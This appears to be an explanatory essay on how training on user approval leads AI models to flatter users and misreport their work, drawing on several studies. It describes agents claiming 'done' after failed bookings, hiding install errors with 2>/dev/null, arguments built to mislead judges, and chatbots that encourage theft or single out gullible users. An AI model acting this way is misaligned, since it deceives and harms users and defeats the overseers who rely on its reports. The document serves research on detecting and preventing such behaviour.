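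The clearest warning came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model before its release. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

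OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and publish each update's known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This could help when users later discover that advice was bad, as a traveller would if she missed her connection, but it would help less when they never find out.

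OpenAI's evidence does not prove that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings causes sycophancy, though the case is often treated as proof. OpenAI called its findings an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Neither account reports a version trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs reward, which would be the obvious way to isolate its effect. The thumbs reward plausibly contributed, and the episode clearly shows that user approval did not reveal the problem.

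### How flattering advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of flattering advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models did or to disapprove of those actions.

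The table gives the differences between the flattering and the critical advice, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

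People also trusted the flattering adviser more and were more willing to return to it. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. Whether the adviser's style was warm or neutral made no significant difference to their judgement. Participants who thought the advice came from an AI rated it lower than those who thought it came from a person, but were influenced just as much. Many described the flattering adviser as "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether a model is biased may not reveal that it flatters them.

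Participants gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise, and developers collect this kind of immediate feedback. But neither condition was neutral, so some of the gap could come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying praise. In the live chats, the effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, and nobody had independently judged who was in the right, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. Still, the effects went in the same direction in all three experiments, which makes a one-off result unlikely.

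Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models of the GPT-4o generation on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. In one example given by the news site The Decoder, the writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

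### Sycophancy in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. An AI judge graded the replies, and in two checks it matched human verdicts about 92% and 93% of the time. The messages were deliberately difficult, so the figures are not rates for everyday use, and they don't cover models released since.

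Averaged across models, the rate of agreement was 34.2% with users who showed little openness to disagreement and 14.0% with users who showed a lot. The users most likely to give a correction a thumbs down were therefore the least likely to receive one.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase. The profiles and messages were synthetic, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated them. Still, the result raises a concern about more personalisation, one of the remedies OpenAI proposed in 2025. Letting users choose a model's personality may give them more control, but personalisation that also gives the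 model more information about them could increase inappropriate agreement.

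## Why hidden outcomes make a good report pay more than a good result

A traveller who believes that 40 minutes is enough to change planes can check the airport's advice before she rates a reply that agrees with her. She can't check most of what a booking assistant does, because her screen doesn't show it, so her rating of that work can reward only the assistant's report.

### What the user doesn't see

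When she reads that she has a flight and a room with free cancellation, she may be missing three different things.

- What the assistant did. It may have submitted the hotel's form, received an error and written the same cheerful message anyway. The difference shows up only in the record of its tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other programs.
- Facts the assistant knew. The hotel's page may have said that the room was non-refundable, just as a shopping assistant may have read that a laptop lacks the port its user needs.
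- Consequences still to come. The hotel may turn her away in three weeks because it sold too many rooms.

The tool record would show whether the booking went through, and the hotel's page would show whether she can cancel. But no record on the day of booking would show whether the hotel will turn her away.

Personal agents now send email and make purchases through their users' own accounts, so more of their work happens out of the user's sight. Recent studies measure how far agents' reports depart from the work they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026)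 found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated success. One agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, even though it had sent its changes to the wrong place.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed users' accounts of failures and classed 10.3% of them as agents misstating what they had done. One user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged. Such accounts leave out false reports that nobody discovered. These figures show that an agent's report of "done" is often unreliable, but not that user ratings caused the false reports.

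### What "done" is worth

Suppose a successful booking is worth +1 to the traveller. A failure that the assistant reports is worth −1, because she has to start again. A hidden failure is worth −2, because she finds out at the hotel desk. If she sees "done", she believes with probability 0.9 that the booking succeeded, so the message looks to her as if it is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

An honest error message looks worth −1 to her, which is correct. That is 1.7 below "done", so in the Bradley–Terry model the probability that she prefers "done" is sigmoid(1.7), or about 85%. If the booking has failed, she will probably prefer the message that leaves her worse off.

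Now let b be her belief that "done" means success. Hiding a failure earns more than reporting it when

b − 2(1 − b) > −1

which simplifies to b > 1/3. She could think that "done" is more likely false than true and still reward it over an honest error message. Making hidden failures more costly raises this threshold, but not always by enough. If a hidden failure were worth −11, the threshold would be 83%, so at a belief of 0.9 she would still prefer "done".

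Training can turn this preference into a habit, as it can with flattery. At β = 0.2, a reward gap of 1.7 multiplies the odds of the false message by e^8.5, or about 4,900. If the reference model wrote "done" after 0.1% of failed bookings, the best policy would write it after 83%. Later experiments with simulated booking agents produced false reports of this kind.

### Why more ratings don't help

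More ratings reduce random errors, such as a traveller pressing the wrong button, but not an error that every traveller makes. When a failure is hidden, "done" still looks worth 0.7, which is 2.7 too high, no matter how many travellers rate it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about raters' moods and working conditions. If these shift many raters' choices in the same direction, the learned reward will include that shift, as it would a shift from any other cause.

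The honest message would win more often if some travellers checked their bookings before rating. Suppose 10% open the hotel's website and find that the booking failed. They prefer "done" only 27% of the time, but "done" still wins about 79% of comparisons overall. About 60% of travellers would have to check for the honest message to win half the time.

### A model of ratings based on partial observations

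*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of this problem. It points out that ChatGPT can read web pages its users never see, yet those users still give its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down.

In their model, s is everything that happened, step by step, including any messages the assistant wrote. The policy sees all of it. The user sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log or a final message. She then forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each sequence of events s′ that might lie behind what she saw. If G(s) is the true value to her of what happened, called the return, the value she infers is

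G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

This is the calculation that gave 0.7. The user compares two observations according to the Bradley–Terry model, using these inferred values in place of the true ones. Ordinary RLHF assumes she saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs, up to an added constant, and trains the policy to maximise it. Lang and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO.

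The gap between the two returns can go either way:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A hidden booking failure has an overestimation error of 2.7. A real success has an underestimation error of 0.3, because the traveller isn't quite sure it happened.

Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy does, then define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the one that is truly best for the user (not the frozen reference model of the KL penalty). A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and looks better to the user. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but is truly worse for her, because it gave up something valuable to make a good impression. Their example of overjustification is a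 PhD student who spends his whole weekly hour with his adviser proving how much work he has done. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what the student should do next.

### The theorem

J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average inferred return. Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. They prove that the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second.

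The proof is short. For any sequence of events, overestimation minus underestimation equals the inferred return minus the true one, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy gives

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy that ratings favour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both.

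The booking example shows the parts of this equation. Suppose 60% of booking attempts succeed, and compare an assistant that reports its failures with one that always writes "done":

| Policy | True return, J | Inferred return, J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Always writes "done" | −0.20 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.18 |

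The second policy gets higher ratings, although it is worse for the traveller. Its overestimation is higher than the first policy's and its underestimation is the same, so it shows deceptive inflation but not overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality, in which the rating error in the worse policy's favour must be at least as large as the true return it loses. Here the traveller loses 0.40 and the error is 1.08.

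The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the learner has unlimited data. Real people choose less consistently than this, and Lang and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad with them. The theorem doesn't establish how often the policy with the highest ratings differs from the one with the highest true return, or that a real training run will reach the highest-rated policy. A policy can also show deceptive inflation without anything resembling a plan to deceive, because the term is defined only by what users come to believe and which policy they reward.

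### Could users learn to be sceptical?

Travellers might eventually notice that the assistant always writes "done". Their belief in success would then fall to 0.6, the true rate, and they would value the message at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is the policy's true average return. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if a perfectly rational user knows the policy and how the environment works, inferred and true returns agree on average.

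But −0.2 is still better than −1, so a traveller who knows the success rate will still choose "done" over an error message, even when "done" is false. Her ratings would favour the honest policy only if she judged whole policies and knew how each one reports failures. She would then value the honest assistant at 0.2 and the other at −0.2. In practice, she rates single replies without knowing which policy produced them.

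*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that a user can keep accurate beliefs even when an assistant withholds information, if she knows its policy. If the policy changes over time, she must also know the rule for how it changes. Nobody outside the developer knows all this about a commercial assistant.

### Hiding an installation error

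In Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software while the user sees only a log. In one, the agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, then may try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the chip. It can add 2>/dev/null to the command to discard error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

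Installing only the drivers is worth 1. If CUDA also works, the total is 11. If CUDA fails and the log shows it, the total is −4, and if the agent hides the failure, it is −5. Suppose the user sees a log that mentions only the drivers and thinks there is an even chance of a hidden failure. She values it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than −4, so the agent scores higher by hiding the error. An honest error message would score higher only if she were more than 83% sure of a hidden failure.

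When users are very suspicious, a different problem arises, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of working. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, whereas an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But if the user is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4. Ratings then favour the open attempt, so the agent tries an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding anything.

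### Too much detail, or no work at all

In the other example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally produces no message, so to the user it looks the same as no attempt. The agent can use a verbose setting to prove that the installation worked, but this produces a long log that the user would rather not read.

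Count stopping after Python as zero. A NumPy installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, a visible failure −1, and a long log takes 1 away from a success. The apparent values depend on how likely the user thinks it is that silence means success:

| After installing Python, the agent | True value | Apparent value if trust is 90% | Apparent value if trust is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
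| Installs NumPy normally | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent gets the most credit by not installing NumPy at all when the user's trust is above 30%, and by producing the long log when it is below. The normal installation never gets the best rating, because a silent success looks the same to the user as stopping, and an attempt also risks a visible failure.

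Stopping in front of a trusting user meets the formal definitions of both failures, because it creates false credit and removes the underestimation that would have followed a silent success. The label "overjustification" can therefore apply to an agent that has not justified anything, which makes the formal result broader than the everyday meaning of its terms.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on a simulated user's choices, while varying her beliefs and the penalties. The CUDA results matched the theory exactly. The NumPy results matched except in four cases, where the agent produced a long log although the theory predicted it would stop.

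### When no way of rating works

Asking users to rate differently, for instance by being stricter with unproven success, does not always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions, which can be applied to the hotel booking. The assistant can book a refundable room, book a non-refundable one, or report that it found nothing. The traveller wants the refundable room, but both bookings produce the same message. Attempts to book the refundable room sometimes fail visibly, while the non-refundable room is always available.

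If she rates the confirmation above the report of failure, the assistant does best by booking the non-refundable room, because that gets a confirmation every time. If she rates the report of failure higher, it does best by never booking anything. However she rates them, her ratings never favour trying for the refundable room. That can change only if she is shown something different, for example if the assistant has to show her the hotel's cancellation terms.

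### What ratings cannot reveal, even to a learner that knows the user's beliefs

A learning method that modelled what users see and believe could improve on ordinary RLHF. If the model showed that the traveller had mistaken a hidden failure for a success, the method could treat her approval as approval of success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists working backwards from a model of human behaviour as one way to handle biased raters, along with avoiding situations in which the bias is extreme.

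Lang and colleagues prove that this may still not be enough. The traveller's ratings of "done" reveal only a weighted average of two values:

0.9 × value of success + 0.1 × value of a hidden failure = 0.7

The true values, 1 and −2, satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and 7. A learner that settled on the second pair would conclude that she values hidden failures highly, and more ratings of the same message could not correct it. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the returns that cancels out under each belief the user might form and so leaves all her choices the same. They count only changes that could come from assigning a reward to each state and adding up the rewards.

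The ambiguity is dangerous in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a learner can infer only the average value of those two cases from the ratings. It could assign a very high value to success with suppressed messages, and the agent would then suppress them every time. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the learner can infer the value of each step from the other logs, which leaves only one possible value for a silent success.

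A learner that correctly models raters' beliefs can even do worse than one that ignores hidden outcomes. Suppose two actions look identical to raters and are equally good, and a third is visibly better. Ordinary RLHF correctly picks the third. But for a learner that models beliefs, the ratings also fit an explanation in which one of the identical-looking actions is wonderful and the other terrible. If the learner adopts that explanation, it picks the wrong action.

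### A small test of a corrected learner

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of the installation examples. They gave the learner the simulated user's exact beliefs and the exact probabilities of her choices. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy all four times, and the corrected learner chose the right one three times:

| Task | User's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected learner |
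|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops (correct) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% success | Stops | Installs normally (correct) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% success | Long log | Installs normally (correct) |

The ambiguity explains the one failure. It was also present in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result to luck. Only the two NumPy results really support the method, and they come from a tiny environment where the learner already knew everything about the user's beliefs and had to learn only what she valued.

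Lang accepted a related point in a comment on his blog post about the paper, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*. He wrote that "we'd still be doomed" even if a developer already knew exactly how users valued every observation. The developer still wouldn't know what the users couldn't see.

### Are belief models realistic?

Nobody who reads "done" assigns a probability to every possible sequence of clicks, forms and server errors. Lang and Forré (2025) accept this objection to the earlier theory in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, and suggest that people think in features, such as "the room exists" or "she can cancel for free". The user's belief is then how strongly she thinks each feature is present, and the return is the sum of the features, each weighted by how much she values it.

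This also gives a clearer condition for when the ambiguity disappears. The user's beliefs across different observations must vary enough to separate the features. Suppose some confirmations include a reservation number, which raises the traveller's belief in success from 0.9 to 0.99. Such a message looks worth 0.97. The ratings now provide a second equation,

0.99 × value of success + 0.01 × value of a hidden failure = 0.97

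and only the values 1 and −2 satisfy both. This works only if the learner knows that the beliefs are 0.9 and 0.99. Lang and colleagues had proved that small mistakes about beliefs cause only small mistakes about values when there is no ambiguity, but "small" depends on the case. If the learner assumed 0.95 instead of 0.9 for the plain message, it would put the value of a hidden failure at about −5.7 instead of −2.

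Lang and Forré also relax the requirement for an exact model. A belief model can be useful if it is able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the person's true beliefs allow. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this preliminary idea. Li and colleagues remain unconvinced by belief models that developers specify by hand, because such models do not transfer to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. That seems right for current agents, since a developer can list what a user might believe about two software packages, but not about everything an assistant might do with her email account.

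### Other theories of hidden work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees who are rewarded for measurable tasks neglect the ones that are hard to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI. It treats the quality of a piece of work as having several separate dimensions, only some of which the developer evaluates. If an agent has limited effort and the evaluation influences it at all, the agent puts no more than the ideal effort into the unevaluated dimensions, and usually less.

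Wang and Huang argue that tools make this worse, because each tool adds a dimension of quality and so does each pair of tools that work together. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give 15 dimensions and 20 tools give 210. A developer who can check three dimensions per tool would cover all 15 with 5 tools, but only 60 of 210, or 29%, with 20 tools. This calculation assumes that each dimension needs its own check. But a single check of the hotel's reservation system can confirm that several tools worked together correctly, so coverage need not fall this fast when a program can verify the final result.

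Emmons and colleagues find that even an assistant that completely shares the user's goals should sometimes withhold information. One reason is that people may make more mistakes when they have more to read. The user who dislikes long installation logs is a mild case. How much an assistant reveals is therefore a poor measure of its honesty.

Li and colleagues propose that another model, the monitor, read the full record for the user and look for deception in the agent's work. A verifier checks the monitor's accusations against the record, and the agent is penalized for each one that holds up. In the booking example, if every hidden failure were caught, a penalty above 1.7 would make it better for the agent to report a failure than to hide it. If the monitor caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 3.4. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough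 penalty, every stable outcome of this game is honest. The result still holds if the verifier makes some errors, as long as honest monitoring still scores best and the penalty still outweighs the gain from deception.

They trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on role-playing, search and shopping tasks. Their method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing. It also beat them at completing tasks without deception, by 15.3% in search and 39.8% in shopping. It still helped when the monitor was clearly weaker than the agent. The monitor can expose a failed booking or a non-refundable rate if the evidence is in the record, but it cannot check whether the hotel will honour the reservation three weeks later.

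## Experiments in which models win approval without earning it

The theory of hidden outcomes predicts that training on approval can favour a good report over a good result. Two studies from 2024 tested this prediction. In one, people judged models' work before and after training. In the other, researchers trained models on simulated users' ratings.

### Judges with three minutes, or ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check models' work on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so judges had to rely partly on the argument. In the programming task, a model wrote a program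 to solve a problem, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program.

The judges had reason to be careful, because correct verdicts earned them more money. The 35 who did the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten who checked programs were students with Python experience. None of them knew whether an output came from the trained or the untrained version. The researchers knew the right answers for the reading task because earlier readers without a time limit had agreed on them, and they could check the programs against an average of 34 tests per problem.

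Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a third, so they wrote a rule that imitated the judges' habits. In a pilot study, judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The rule's correlation with a judge's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two judges.

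The table compares the models before and after this training, on 250 questions for each task:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
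| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the second row, judges ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it isn't affected by the trained model failing on different questions.

The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become lazier. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of judges made more mistakes when evaluating the trained model, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models did become more accurate, and judges' acceptance of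 wrong outputs rose much less.

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its error. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges stopped trying to follow it and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem.

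### What the reward model could not read

The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of what the study found. During training, the two reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, they could reward arguments for sounding convincing but could not check them.

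The policy didn't receive most of each passage either, because the program cut passages off after a few hundred tokens. The critics had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified about 88% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. In those cases the policy could only guess and then defend its guess. The critics reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, and the reward again rose without any gain in accuracy. But the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

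They then gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward, to more than 70%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Withholding the passage therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the earlier fall in accuracy as the reward rose also depended on the older model or its prompts.

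Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article approximates their judgments, and that much training software cuts off long inputs. However, their paper describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not mention that the passages were missing. The critics are right that the reading results reveal little about what happens when developers give the policy and the reward model the text they need.

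The results do support the narrower conclusion that training against a judge without access to the facts produced arguments that also misled people who had the facts but too little time to check them. Users who can't see an assistant's tool calls are in a similar position to that judge. The comparison is imperfect, because a booking assistant usually has information showing whether the booking failed, whereas this policy often had no way to find the right answer.

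The criticism weakens the programming result less. The training program cut off the descriptions of about a third of the problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the tests with human judges. The programming result is still reasonable evidence that rewarding only what a hurried judge checks makes wrong programs harder to catch. But the reward was a rule that the researchers wrote, so the experiment doesn't show how often a reward model trained on real feedback would have the same effect.

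### Training on simulated thumbs

Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped lead a study of user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, in four settings where they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 starting prompts for them:

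| Setting | Starting prompts | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | 76,800 | To encourage harmful wishes |
| Booking assistant | 12,800 | To hide failed bookings or discourage booking |
| Advice about a risky action | 25,600 | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | To agree with even extreme views |

Another language model simulated the user. It rated each of the assistant's messages from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged these ratings over each conversation. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down, and ignored the rest. They trained the policy on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single ratings, and collected new conversations with the updated policy. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

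The original model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the settings, except for some of its advice about risky actions. The researchers did not show it any examples of lying or manipulation, so these could first appear only by chance, when random sampling produced a slightly different reply. Selection by rating then increases their share of the training data. If the model left out the error in 2% of its replies to failed bookings, and these replies always got the highest ratings, they would make up 32% of the liked examples. Training on them makes such replies more common, and the next round can select the most successful. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

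### How the booking assistant learned to hide failures

In this setting, users wanted to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets to an event. In one example, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for his parents' anniversary. The assistant asks for the date and theatre, then calls a search tool, which returns a database error. The assistant must then reply to the user, who never sees the call or the error.

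If the assistant mentioned the booking error, the simulated user tended to give it a poor rating. Training made the assistant rarely mention the error and taught it three ways to avoid doing so. It could claim the booking had succeeded, sometimes with made-up details. It could question the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Or it could act as if it had never tried to book and ask for more information.

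The false confirmation is the behaviour the theory of hidden outcomes predicts. The other two are less obvious, because the assistant can do both without saying anything false about the booking. A user who decides to stay home because of the weather never learns that the tool failed, and may be grateful for the advice.

### The therapy chatbot and the other two settings

Users of the therapy chatbot described a problem such as gambling, drinking, theft or violence and said they wanted to give in to it. In the first version of the experiment, all of them rewarded the chatbot for supporting this wish. The chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences and began to encourage the users. One user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of stealing medicine from her pharmacy and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described the theft as a loan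 and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

The political setting also rewarded agreement. The original model already tended to agree with users, and training extended this to extreme views. The model was severely sycophantic in both settings, but in the therapy setting this could lead a user to commit a crime or hurt himself.

In the third setting, users were undecided about taking a risk. One asked whether online bingo was a safe way to relax or might lead to worse gambling. A second model estimated how likely the chatbot's answer was to persuade the user. If the user went ahead, the simulation gave him a good experience, which could raise his rating of the chatbot's next message. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which greatly increased how often users took the risk. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so well. But a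 first bet or cigarette can be pleasant, and a rating given that evening wouldn't reflect any harm that came later.

### Why two users in a hundred were enough

Most people who ask a therapist for help with an addiction do not want encouragement to continue. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a majority who gave good ratings to sound advice and a minority who gave them to harmful encouragement. The chatbot also received notes on each user's history and character, much like those a commercial assistant's memory feature provides. The notes on users in the minority suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

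Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect did not appear to weaken much as the susceptible group became smaller.

It may seem surprising that such a small group could have this effect. Suppose that encouraging a harmful wish scores 3 points more than good advice with a susceptible user and 5 points less with anyone else. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, encouragement would be a bad choice, because it would change the average score by

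0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.84

But a policy can give a different reply to each input, and the notes are part of the input. If the chatbot can tell from them who is susceptible, it can encourage only those users and gain 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points on average, without losing any points with other users. The size of the susceptible group affects how much the chatbot gains and how many examples it learns from, but not which reply scores best with a susceptible user.

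When the notes leave some doubt, let p be the probability that this user is susceptible. Encouragement then scores higher if

3p > 5(1 − p)

or p > 0.625. The chatbot doesn't need certainty, only a strong enough clue.

This also explains why a model can rarely single out a paid rater. The model has the user's messages and perhaps notes from earlier conversations, but it usually has no information about the rater who will later compare two replies. If 2% of raters were susceptible, p would be 0.02 for every reply, far below 0.625. The model could still learn tricks that work on raters in general, such as the convincing arguments in Wen and colleagues' study. The exception, as Williams and colleagues point out, is a rater who writes the prompts and talks with the model before choosing, as Anthropic's hired workers did. That rater's messages could contain the same kind of clue as a user's.

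### Clues other than gullibility

Williams and colleagues tested whether the model's targeting depended on the word "gullible" in the notes by varying the clue in further experiments, in which half the users were susceptible. In one, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and learned this faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first, which slows its discovery of the harmful replies.

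They also removed the notes altogether. When the user's first message made the difference between the groups fairly clear, the chatbot again learned faster than with the original notes. When the difference was subtle, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

In the hardest version, both groups sent identical first messages, so the chatbot could tell who was susceptible only from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. A chatbot that targets susceptible users without being certain who they are thus also harms people who would never have rewarded the harmful behavior. The researchers expect these rates to depend on how common susceptible users are. This follows from the calculation above, because p is lower for every ambiguous user when susceptible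 users are rarer.

This makes personalisation risky even when the developer trains one shared model. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but here ordinary training on ratings created one that was triggered by a type of person.

### Adding safety data, or filtering the ratings

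The researchers tested two safeguards. The first mixed examples of safe and unsafe replies from public datasets, including HH-RLHF, into every round. This helped little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, probably because they did not directly contradict the ratings. They taught the model to refuse dangerous requests from users in general, but a model can do that and still encourage the few users whose notes contain the right clue.

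The second safeguard was a filter. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and vetoed those it considered harmful. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general question about whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful
- the same question accompanied by a list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general question again, but with vetoed conversations added to the thumbs-down examples instead of being discarded.

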